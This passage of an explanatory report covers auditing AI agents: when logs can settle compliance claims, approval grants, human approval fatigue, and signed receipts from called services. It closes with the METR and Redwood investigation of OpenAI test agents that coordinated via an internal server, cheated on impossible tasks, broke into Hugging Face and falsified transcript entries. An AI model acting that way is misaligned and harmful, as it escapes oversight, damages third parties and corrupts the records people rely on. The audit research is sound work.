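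The auditor cannot draw the same conclusion about tx-31. No surviving log contains a grant for it either, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, and the grant may have been lost with it. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a record lacks a field that a policy depends on, the auditor cannot determine whether the agent complied, no matter how many other entries there are. Zhao's team would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

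The rule gives an operator with something to hide a reason to lose the server's log, because "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". The paper leaves open for discussion who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the evidence to settle a claim. Until a contract or a regulator answers that question, a customer would be wise to treat repeated undecidable verdicts as a bad sign.

State E covers the fourth email discussed earlier, which either the agent or a person using its account may have sent. If the gateway recorded which program submitted each message, a verifier could use its log to determine who sent the email.

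### Why one email can refute the claim

In State C, one email was enough to reach a verdict, while no number of emails like tx-19 would be enough on its own. Zhao's team derives this difference from a simple model. The model assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave actions out but never invents any. Independent writers such as the gateway accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. The model also assumes that an approval logged for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

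A world w is one possible history of March, including all the records it left behind. Write R(w) for the records the auditor reads in that world, and C(w) for whether the claim is true there. A decision rule sees only R(w). It is sound if it never returns "supported" in a world where the claim is false, or "contradicted" in one where it is true. Zhao's lemma then runs:

If R(w₁) = R(w₂), but C(w₁) is true and C(w₂) is false, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both worlds.

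The rule has the same input in w₁ and w₂, so it returns the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.

The claim is that every email in scope had a valid grant, so a single email without one makes it false. Email tx-23 is such an email. The gateway's record establishes that it was delivered, the agent's entry establishes that the agent sent it, and the complete server log establishes that no grant existed for it. These three records disprove the claim even if half of the others are missing.

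To support the claim, the auditor must know the whole of S. Suppose the auditor matches 300 emails to 300 grants. The records would be the same if the agent had also sent a 301st email without approval, through a route that the independent logs don't record, and had omitted it from its own log. By the lemma, the verdict is "undecidable", and matching more emails won't change it. The auditor needs evidence that rules out a 301st email, such as proof that every email must go through the gateway.

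If only the agent's log contains the approval, or if the server's log omits the recipient, the records could be the same even if nobody approved sending that email to that recipient.

### If the log may also contain inventions

Dai and colleagues made a coding harness add false entries to its own log, so it isn't safe to assume that the audited party never invents anything. Dropping that assumption adds worlds to the model without removing any. Any two worlds that forced an "undecidable" verdict are still there, so every result about when support is impossible still holds. But a contradiction has to hold in every world that fits the records, and it may fail in some of the added ones.

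If the agent's log entry for tx-23 could be false, the verdict on that email drops from "contradicted" to "undecidable". The gateway's log shows a delivery from an account that people may also use, and only the agent's log attributes the email to the agent. An employee might have sent the document to the press and then added an entry blaming the agent. The claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so in that case tx-23 would not count against it. An auditor can fairly presume that a firm as a whole would not invent evidence against itself, but that presumption is weak for an individual employee with access to the firm's logs.

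The operator can also benefit from invented entries. A false entry that a person was logged in to the account at the time could move an unapproved email out of scope. Under Zhao's model, an entry for an email that never left the firm has to count as a real event. Without the model's assumption, the auditor can treat that entry only as possibly invented until they find a matching delivery.

The remedy, as for state E, is a gateway that records which program sent each email. The delivery, sender, recipient and fingerprint then all come from the gateway, and the approval comes from the server. The verdict on P-7 no longer depends on the agent's log, so false entries in that log cannot change it. The verdict still depends on the assumption that the identity team and the IT department are independent and keep accurate logs, which a customer who doubts the whole firm has no reason to accept.

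### A click in the agent's window and a grant from the server

Zhao's firm follows AIMS, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. AIMS applies OAuth, a widely used protocol for giving one program limited access to another. In September 2026, an IETF working group adopted an individual draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it with AIMS. The July text of the individual draft (IETF, 2026) states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must turn them into a grant from the authorisation server.

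Under P-7, a bound approval would go like this:

1. The agent asks the server for permission to send a file with a certain fingerprint to a certain recipient.
2. The server contacts the person outside the agent's interface, for example through an authenticator app on a phone. The agent never handles the person's credentials.
3. The person approves. The server logs the grant and issues a signed token for it.
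4. The agent sends the email, and the gateway computes the fingerprint of the attachment that actually leaves.

If the agent changes the attachment or the recipient after the approval, the grant no longer matches the delivery. If the person approved by clicking in a chat window instead, the agent can make the same change without being noticed, because the software that displayed the dialog also writes the record of what the person saw. In the worked case, the auditor compares the grant with the delivery afterwards. Zhao's team recommends that the gateway compare them before delivery, which would have stopped tx-23.

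P-7 requires the recipient and fingerprint, but AIMS leaves such policies to each deployment. The IETF draft describes short-lived transaction tokens that stop working if someone changes the details, such as the amount of a payment. The draft also acknowledges that its suggested protocol for contacting the person works poorly when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task, which is when many agents ask.

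Nobody can read a document from its fingerprint, so the approval screen has to show the document itself. Even then, the grant doesn't prove that the person opened it. What happened before the approval can matter too. Nian and colleagues imagine a policy check that blocks an agent's first email. The agent changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the second attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the approval was ordinary or a way around the check.

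### How carefully people approve

A valid grant establishes that a person said yes. Most measurements of how much attention people pay when they approve an agent's actions come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. These rates do not prove carelessness, since most commands an agent proposes are routine and deserve approval.

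Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is a better test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

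The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers at work may check more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but testers who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose when to make the swap at random.

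Smaller and less direct studies suggest the same thing. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. These fall into two groups, with a few reports in both. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the command doesn't show what the script contains.

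Someone who watches an agent and stops it when it goes wrong may be supervising it well, but would leave no approvals for an auditor to match to the emails. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

From August 2026, the classifier decides by default whether to approve actions in new Claude Code sessions on several plans, unless the user has chosen otherwise. An approval in a log may therefore have come from the classifier. An operator who tells customers that a person approves each action needs to check this setting. The classifier's decision would not satisfy P-7, which requires a person's approval.

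### Reviewing at volume

Code review offers a longer record of how approval changes as the amount of work grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code). In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

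| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests where a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Among pull requests that a human reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 to 31 per cent. A silent approval is the closest thing in these data to a signature on an unread record, though a careful reviewer may have nothing to add.

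The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and that one company with unlimited AI budgets is not typical.

Reviewers do not seem to give code less attention because AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor. Both results suggest that high volume reduces review more than any special trust in AI does.

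### Approving a batch

If volume is the problem, asking a person to approve every email separately may make approval worse. Zhao's team proposes scoped batches. Under P-7, one grant may list several documents for one recipient. Sending a lawyer 40 documents then takes one approval, and the auditor loses no ability to check them, because a script can still match each attachment to the list.

It is less certain whether the approver pays more attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. People clearly engage with plans, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice one wrong document in a list of 40. An experiment could test this by planting such a document, as Anthropic's vendor planted a dangerous command, but none of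 these studies did.

A plan is also less precise than a scoped batch. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. A plan to "send the summary to counsel" does not specify the address or the file's contents, so an auditor could not match the sent email to exact approved details. Better tools can help people set limits. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted scoped permissions 3.5 times as often with the study's tool, ConLeash, as with ordinary prompts.

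Circumstances can change after a person approves an action in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and warn that a permission set earlier may not fit a later context. Suppose a partner approves ten documents for an outside lawyer on Monday, and on Wednesday the firm learns that the lawyer has a conflict of interest. If the agent sends the documents on Thursday, they still match Monday's approval, and the audit passes. Short expiry times reduce this risk but bring back some of the approval prompts.

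### What the rules required in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places duties on high-risk systems, and whether an email agent is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to. Regulation 2026/1744 of July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Second writer required? |
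|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, duties postponed | The system must technically allow automatic logging | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, duties postponed | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much | No |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Law, duties postponed | The provider keeps automatically generated logs under its control, generally for at least six months | No |
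| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Law, duties postponed | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, does the same | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging | Final draft, September 2026 | Not yet published as a standard | Not established |
| prEN 18229-1, the European draft on logging | Under approval, September 2026 | Not yet published as a standard | Not established |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft, September 2026 | Tamper-evident audit records with minimum fields | No |

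None of the four articles would settle the March claim. Articles 19 and 26(6) leave the log with the provider or the deployer, the parties an auditor would be checking. They also cover logs that the AI system itself generates, so they may not cover the authorisation server's log, whose loss left tx-31 undecidable, or the gateway's log. On Article 14, Zhao's team points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence that anybody understood the system or was alert to automation bias.

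The two logging standards may require a second writer, but Zhao's team could not read either text to check.

AIMS comes closest. Its authorisation server is separate from the agent, so a deployment that follows the draft has a second writer for approvals, though it need not have one for the emails themselves. The minimum audit fields in the IETF's July text include the action requested but not its details, so a log that meets the minimum could record only that the agent asked to send an email, without naming the recipient. By Nian and colleagues' result, P-7 would then be undecidable for every email. OWASP, a software security organisation, asks for those details in its 2026 guidance on agents. An IETF draft creates no legal duty, and its "must" applies only to those who choose to implement it.

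Zhao's team proposes that future guidance recommend naming a second writer for every class of consequential action in each deployment, and routinely reconciling the two writers' records. The team has not tested its method. In the test it outlines, researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign what was left. They would count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable" when that was right, and how often auditors wrongly reported a violation.

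## Receipts signed by the service that an agent calls

Zhao's team wants a second writer for every class of consequential action. The service that the agent calls is an obvious candidate. A payment provider, for example, observes the instruction that reaches it and has a signing key that the agent's operators do not hold. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) turns this idea into a protocol called Sello. The paper is a draft dated 30 May 2026 by an independent researcher, with an informal security analysis and a reference implementation.

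Figuera distinguishes the agent's owner, for whom the agent acts, from its operator. Sello suits an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's machines and who trusts neither the agent nor the operator.

### One payment from both ends

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format and illustrates it with a £500 transfer. Six hash-chained entries record the start of the session, a call to a sanctions-screening service, its answer of "clear", the agent's decision to go ahead, the call to the payment service and the end of the session. The agent's side writes all six entries. Signatures are optional and are made with the agent's own key, so an operator with that key could write the same entries even if no screening or payment took place.

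Under Sello, the payment service would make a record too:

1. The agent calls the service and presents an authorisation token, a signed file that gives it permission to act. The token also contains the owner's public encryption key and can list the logs that should get the receipt.
2. The service checks the signature on the token, then makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The service fills in a receipt with the type of action, a fingerprint of the input it received, a fingerprint of the output it returned, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
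4. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the result with its own key and submits it to a public log.
5. The log adds the entry and returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. Later, the owner computes the fingerprint of the token and asks each log for the entries filed under it. The owner checks the proofs and signatures, then decrypts the receipts.

The "denied" status is useful because an agent that tries to pay a blocked account leaves a receipt even though no money moves. The fingerprints are more of a problem. They keep receipts small, but the format doesn't require a receipt to state the amount or the payee, though services may add such fields. If the operator claims that the agent paid £500 to a certain supplier, the owner can compute the fingerprint of that instruction and compare it with the one in the receipt. A mismatch shows that the claim is wrong but not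 what the agent paid.

### The four properties

The first property is that only the service holds the signing key, not the agent, operator or proxy. An operator with full control of the agent's machine can still send made-up entries to the log, but they fail the signature check.

The second is encryption to the owner, without which payment records could not safely go on a public log. The service needs to know which key to use, but it usually doesn't know who owns the agent, and a compromised agent could give it an attacker's key. Figuera therefore puts the owner's key inside the token, where the token issuer's signature protects it. This makes the issuer another party to trust. An operator who obtained a token containing a different key could make calls whose receipts the owner could neither find nor read.

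The third is the public transparency log. The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A transparency log arranges fingerprints in a tree, as Crosby and Wallach's log does. With four receipts a, b, c and d, the log computes H(a, b) and H(c, d), then combines them into a single root. To prove that c is in the log, it supplies d and H(a, b). The owner computes H(c, d), combines it with H(a, b) and checks that the result equals the root. For 100,000 receipts, a proof needs at most 17 fingerprints.

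A log operator could still keep two trees and show different people different roots. Witness co-signing guards against this by having several independent parties sign each root, so that the operator can't replace it unnoticed. The witnesses vouch only for the log, as they did not observe the payment and cannot read the receipt.

Fourth, the owner can find the receipts without help from the agent or operator, using only the token and a private key. Anyone else who holds the token can find and count the same entries and see which service signed each one, but can't read the encrypted contents. An owner who loses the private key loses access to every past receipt.

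### Why the log's clock matters

Each receipt contains the service's timestamp, and the log separately records when it added the entry. Sello uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt is still valid after a service's key has leaked.

Suppose a thief copies the payment service's key on 3 June, and the service finds out and revokes the key on 10 June. On 15 June, the thief signs a false receipt and dates it 1 June. The receipt looks valid because its date is before the theft, but the owner rejects it because the log added it on 15 June, after the key was revoked. Genuine receipts that reached the log before 10 June stay valid. This also lets a service change its keys routinely without invalidating its earlier receipts.

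The rule doesn't help with a forgery that the thief submits on 5 June, because the log's timestamp is earlier than the revocation. Figuera acknowledges this gap. The service could backdate the revocation to 3 June, but the owner would then reject a week of genuine receipts along with the forged ones.

### Who holds the key in other designs

Figuera surveys seven other receipt projects, and in most of them someone on the operator's side signs the receipts. The Agent Passport System has the agent sign, and Agent Receipts has the agent platform sign. Pipelock signs with a sidecar, a separate process that runs next to the agent, and lists signing by an independent third party only as a plan. AgentROA and Attested Intelligence put the signing key in a gateway or portal that the operator controls.

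*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a related design for a different problem, that of models inventing tool results. The runtime, which is the software that executes the model's tool calls, creates receipts with an HMAC key that the model cannot access. If the model claims a call that never took place, it has no valid receipt for that call. This is a good defence against the model, but it does not protect against the operator, who controls the runtime.

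Many of the competing formats are individual IETF drafts, which anyone may submit and which carry no endorsement. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) cites seven others that specify agent records. Sahu's signer is a policy-enforcing program that runs beside the agent. As with NovaFabric, whoever controls the key can sign invented events. Sahu warns that they can also edit an old log and sign it again.

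*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a format that usually relies on a proxy between the agent and its tools. Its main receipt records what a policy check decided. Farley stresses that "allow" means the call was permitted and does not show that the tool ran. In the £500 transfer example, an operator could collect a valid "allow" receipt and never send the money.

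Farley's format also lets a signer attach evidence for a decision, such as a compliance check, and name the outside party it came from. The receipt's signature proves only that the signer claimed the evidence came from that party. Farley counts the evidence as independent only if it carries the named party's own signature, the checker obtained that party's public key by another route, and there are grounds for believing that the receipt's signer doesn't control that key. Two different keys don't establish independence, because one operator can hold both.

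Stone (2026) is less careful in *AIVS*, listing completeness among the things the format proves but meaning only that nobody has inserted or deleted entries in the chain. Stone concedes that a malicious agent could fabricate actions and still produce a valid chain. The format also omits inputs and outputs from each entry's fingerprint, which covers only the tool name, cost, time and four other fields. Anyone who holds the file could therefore change the payee in a signed log without any key, and the chain and signature would still verify.

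In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) address the problem of an operator who later rewrites the log. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and publishes one fingerprint per batch of events on a public blockchain, where nobody can withdraw it. They tested ten forked logs, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent histories. Checking a single log detected none of the forks, but comparing logs with the published fingerprints detected all ten. At 100 events per batch, they estimate that recording 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

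However, they state that completeness is not a goal. The recorder misses any action that bypasses it, and nobody can tell from its log alone that an event is missing from within a batch. As in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, entries written after somebody takes over the machine may also be false. The tampering tests all altered or replaced an existing log, so the perfect detection rates don't cover events that were false when recorded. As future work, they suggest running the interception software in protected hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make the recorder harder to bypass, though not impossible.

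Other systems besides Sello give the receiving service a key. Figuera's comparison marks a project called Signet as lacking this property, but the same paper describes Signet's tool server as signing responses with its own key since version 0.4. Sello's claim to novelty therefore rests on combining all four properties. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension to x402, a protocol for paying for web requests, in which the server signs a receipt for each successful response. Without the extension, according to Vauban Research's *x402 STARK Receipt Format Extension* (2026), the response carries only a reference from the facilitator, an intermediary in the payment, and a checker must contact the facilitator to confirm the amount. The signed receipt removes that step, but it goes to the client that made the request, so an operator who runs the client could delete an inconvenient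 one.

The table applies these designs to the £500 payment and its sanctions check.

| Who holds the key | Examples | What a dishonest operator could still get signed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Sharif's format, Agent Passport System | A sanctions check that nobody ran |
| The agent platform or runtime | Agent Receipts, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* | A payment that never took place |
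| A process beside the agent | Pipelock, Sahu's format | An edited history, signed again from the edit onwards |
| A proxy in front of the tools | Farley's format | An "allow" decision backed by a compliance check that the signer made up |
| The operator's gateway | AgentROA, Attested Intelligence | A log without the payment, if the agent sent it by another route |
| The operator's recorder, with published fingerprints | Bindschaedler and colleagues | A false event, if the operator invents it before the recorder publishes the batch |
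| The receiving service | Figuera's Sello, Signet's co-signing, x402's extension | A genuine screening result for the wrong person |

In the last row, the operator submits a harmless name for screening, and the screening service truthfully signs what it received and returned. The operator can do this without forging anything or getting help from the service. In Sello, the owner can catch this by computing the fingerprint of the correct payee's details, but only if they have the exact input that the service should have received.

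### What a receipt leaves out

A receipt exists only if the agent calls an outside service and that service issues one. An agent that deletes or copies files on its own machine leaves no receipts. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limitation. An owner who finds an empty log cannot tell whether the agent was idle or took actions that left no receipts.

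Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which the token would name certain services that must send a signed signal every few seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. A gap in the signals would suggest that somebody was blocking them. The operator could drop these signals too, so Figuera proposes sending some directly to the owner. Nobody has built this. Even an unbroken series of signals would not reveal a payment through a provider that issues no receipts.

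The service also doesn't observe why the agent acted. A hidden instruction on a web page and a legitimate request from the owner can produce the same £500 transfer and the same receipt. Figuera recommends keeping the agent's own trace, including its prompts and reasoning, and comparing it with the receipts.

A receipt also doesn't show who approved the payment. The token shows only that its issuer let the agent use the service, possibly for a month of payments. Sello's receipt has no required field for an approver, so an auditor would still need a grant from an authorisation server, as in the March email case. A token issued for a single payment after a person approved it could link the payment to that approval, but Sello doesn't require such a token.

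### Ten receipts out of twenty

Suppose the agent made 20 payments but the log returns only ten receipts, each with a valid signature and proof of inclusion. The owner cannot tell from these receipts that ten others are missing, because a proof of inclusion shows that a receipt is in the log, not that the log returned every matching receipt.

The log operator may have withheld the other ten, or the owner may have asked the wrong log. The log may also hold entries that its search index doesn't cover. This last problem affects Sello's first version, which uses Sigstore Rekor, an existing public log for software signatures. Rekor may not support searches by token fingerprint without extra infrastructure. Sello's code for searching Rekor carries a notice that it finds receipts but does not prove that it has found them all.

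Figuera offers three remedies:

- The log signs a statement that its answer includes every match up to a given size of the log.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it locally, which is expensive.
- The service submits each receipt to several independent logs, so that one dishonest log cannot hide it alone.

All three deal with receipts that reached a log and can't recover one that the service never submitted. To keep calls fast, Figuera suggests that the service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. If the service crashes in between, the payment goes through without a receipt.

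An auditor reconciling an agent's trace with receipts may find a call that has no receipt. This can have an innocent cause, such as an incomplete index. Figuera's account of missing entries includes such causes, but Figuera also writes that a missing receipt means either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. A receipt with no matching entry in the agent's log is stronger evidence than a missing receipt, because a party outside the operator's control has signed for an event that the log omits.

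The firm that owns the agent holds both the tokens and the key that decrypts the receipts, so a customer who doubts the firm cannot be sure of seeing every receipt. The firm could hand over the token for 15 payments and hide the token for the other five. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt receipts to a regulator's key, which would let the regulator read them without the firm's cooperation, though the regulator would still have to find them.

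### When the service helps the operator

Sello assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. If the payment provider and the operator agree to invent a payment, its receipt still verifies. Figuera replies that real actions often involve several services. An invented £500 payment might have a receipt from the payment provider but none from the screening service, which would look suspicious. Figuera doesn't formalise this defence, and it fails for any action that involves only one service. It also needs the honest services to issue receipts reliably, because a genuine payment with a lost receipt would look suspicious too.

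Collusion is easiest when the operator owns the service. Figuera lists tool servers as possible witnesses, but a firm may run its own tool servers on the same machines as its agent. Sello's registry maps each key to a service's name and public key but doesn't record who controls the service. Farley's test addresses this problem in principle, but someone still has to find out who controls each key.

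A service acting alone can also sign an old event again and pass it off as new. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they match in service, token, action, input, output and time to the second. Since the service sets the time on the receipt, it can avoid the rule by writing a time one minute later. The rule may also treat two real £500 payments made in the same second as one, unless the service's responses differ, for example in their transaction numbers.

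### Speed, incentives and adoption

Figuera timed the reference implementation on a laptop. The service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the action. Checking 100,000 receipts in a batch would take about 32 seconds of processor time. A service handling 1,000 calls per second in one process would spend about 45 per cent of that process's time on receipts, which is manageable but not negligible. The test used a mock log inside the same program, so it didn't measure the delay of sending receipts to a public log.

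By comparison, the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds about 0.05 milliseconds and stores 512 bytes per event. They measured this mostly on synthetic events and checked it on 38 events from real coding-agent runs.

The bigger obstacle is that services gain little by issuing receipts. They would pay for the software and key management, and a signed receipt could later be used as evidence against them. Figuera writes that in 2026 no service would have a reason to issue receipts, and suggests three things that might change this.

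Regulation is one way to get services to sign receipts. Figuera points to the logging duties in Articles 12 and 26 of the EU's AI Act and argues that the Commission could specify a receipt format. But those duties do not apply to a payment provider merely because an agent calls it, so requiring such services to sign receipts would probably take a new rule.

Another possibility is to tie receipts to payment, so that a service is paid only if it issues one. This is the most plausible of the three for commercial services, since both sides already need proof of the transaction, and x402's extension shows that adding receipts takes little technical work. It wouldn't help with free services or internal tools. The last possibility is that owners would pay more for services that issue receipts. Figuera expects this to take time because owners would first have to learn why receipts matter.

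Figuera put Sello's adoption at zero in May 2026, and there was still no public evidence of a production deployment by early October. Sello's Python package, released in June, comes with an example that uses a mock calendar and a log on the developer's own computer. The reference implementation had reached version 0.1.15 on Sello's package page. According to x402's documentation, servers can already sign receipts, but there were no public figures on how many do.

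Formats with signers on the operator's side are further along in adoption, by their authors' accounts. Sahu reports that commercial macOS software uses the format in companies and on individual devices. Farley reports more than 10,000 downloads a month and lists 11 implementations, eight of them from Farley's own organisations. The other three are a Microsoft toolkit that reads receipts, an Amazon policy engine that doesn't issue them, and the Rekor log, for which Farley's entry describes a proof of concept.

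## The METR and Redwood Research investigation of agent transcripts at OpenAI

Until services routinely sign receipts, outsiders who want to know what agents did inside a company depend on the company's own records. Three researchers relied on OpenAI's records in the summer of 2026, when they investigated an attack by its agents. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

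The incident began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software through a given vulnerability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Agents discovered they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplies software packages, and about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. They used this message board to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

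The investigators saw none of this happen. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and all the transcripts and board messages they read came from OpenAI.

### The terms

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

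The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure.

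OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it agreed from the start that the investigators could outline the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI let them publish 30 verbatim. OpenAI also removed some figures and parts of some methods.

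The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. They could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators value at about $400,000.

A day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and, by the third visit, had nearly complete transcripts for one week, but it did not get to run the main model or search the training data.

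Wijk and colleagues also disclose that, apart from any contractual limits, they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing, but they stand by their substantive claims. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating accidents.

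### From 285 transcripts to about 1,300

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Search for signs of the intrusion | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The same | The set contained only a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Added transcripts that mentioned the board | The set was nearly complete for the board |

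During the first visit, the investigators asked for more data and received the full contents of the message board late on the last day. On 3 August, they proposed a much wider set of transcripts. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set, saying that the rest would take substantial time to reconstruct. The investigators agreed on the condition that they could describe the gaps.

On the second visit, the investigators measured how much of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then traced about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and found the writers of 25 per cent. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent.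 The transcripts used on both visits therefore covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

OpenAI had selected the first set by searching for terms connected with the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. For the third visit, it searched all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the message board. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. The second method was better for outsiders because they could understand the search rule and judge what it would miss.

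The larger set changed the findings. Before the third visit, the investigators could read the messages but often couldn't tell who had written or acted on them, and they were unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. Afterwards, they could follow joint projects from agent to agent. They also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The detected cases were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

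They made that finding after submitting their report on 7 August. The report warned that the transcripts were incomplete, but a reader could not have known from that warning that some entries were false.

### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

To test the final set, Wijk and colleagues used the message board as a second record. They drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. This is the direction of two-way reconciliation that finds omissions from the transcripts. The counts below follow the layout of Redwood Research's web version.

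| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found a likely writer, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the writer, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found a likely writer but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that likely wrote a script that posted the message, but not when it did so | 1 |
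| Found no writer | 1 |

These rows add up to 101. The investigators report 93 full matches and six partial ones in their text, which leaves one message without a writer. The table has seven partial matches, one of which is probably a double count or a slip. The calculations here use the figures in the text.

Of the 100 messages in the test, 99 came from agents with a transcript in the set, but the action of posting the message appeared in a transcript for only 93. The counts differ because a transcript in the set can have gaps. For example, if an agent posts at nine, ten and eleven o'clock and its transcript stops at half past ten, all three messages came from an agent in the set, but the transcript contains only the first two actions.

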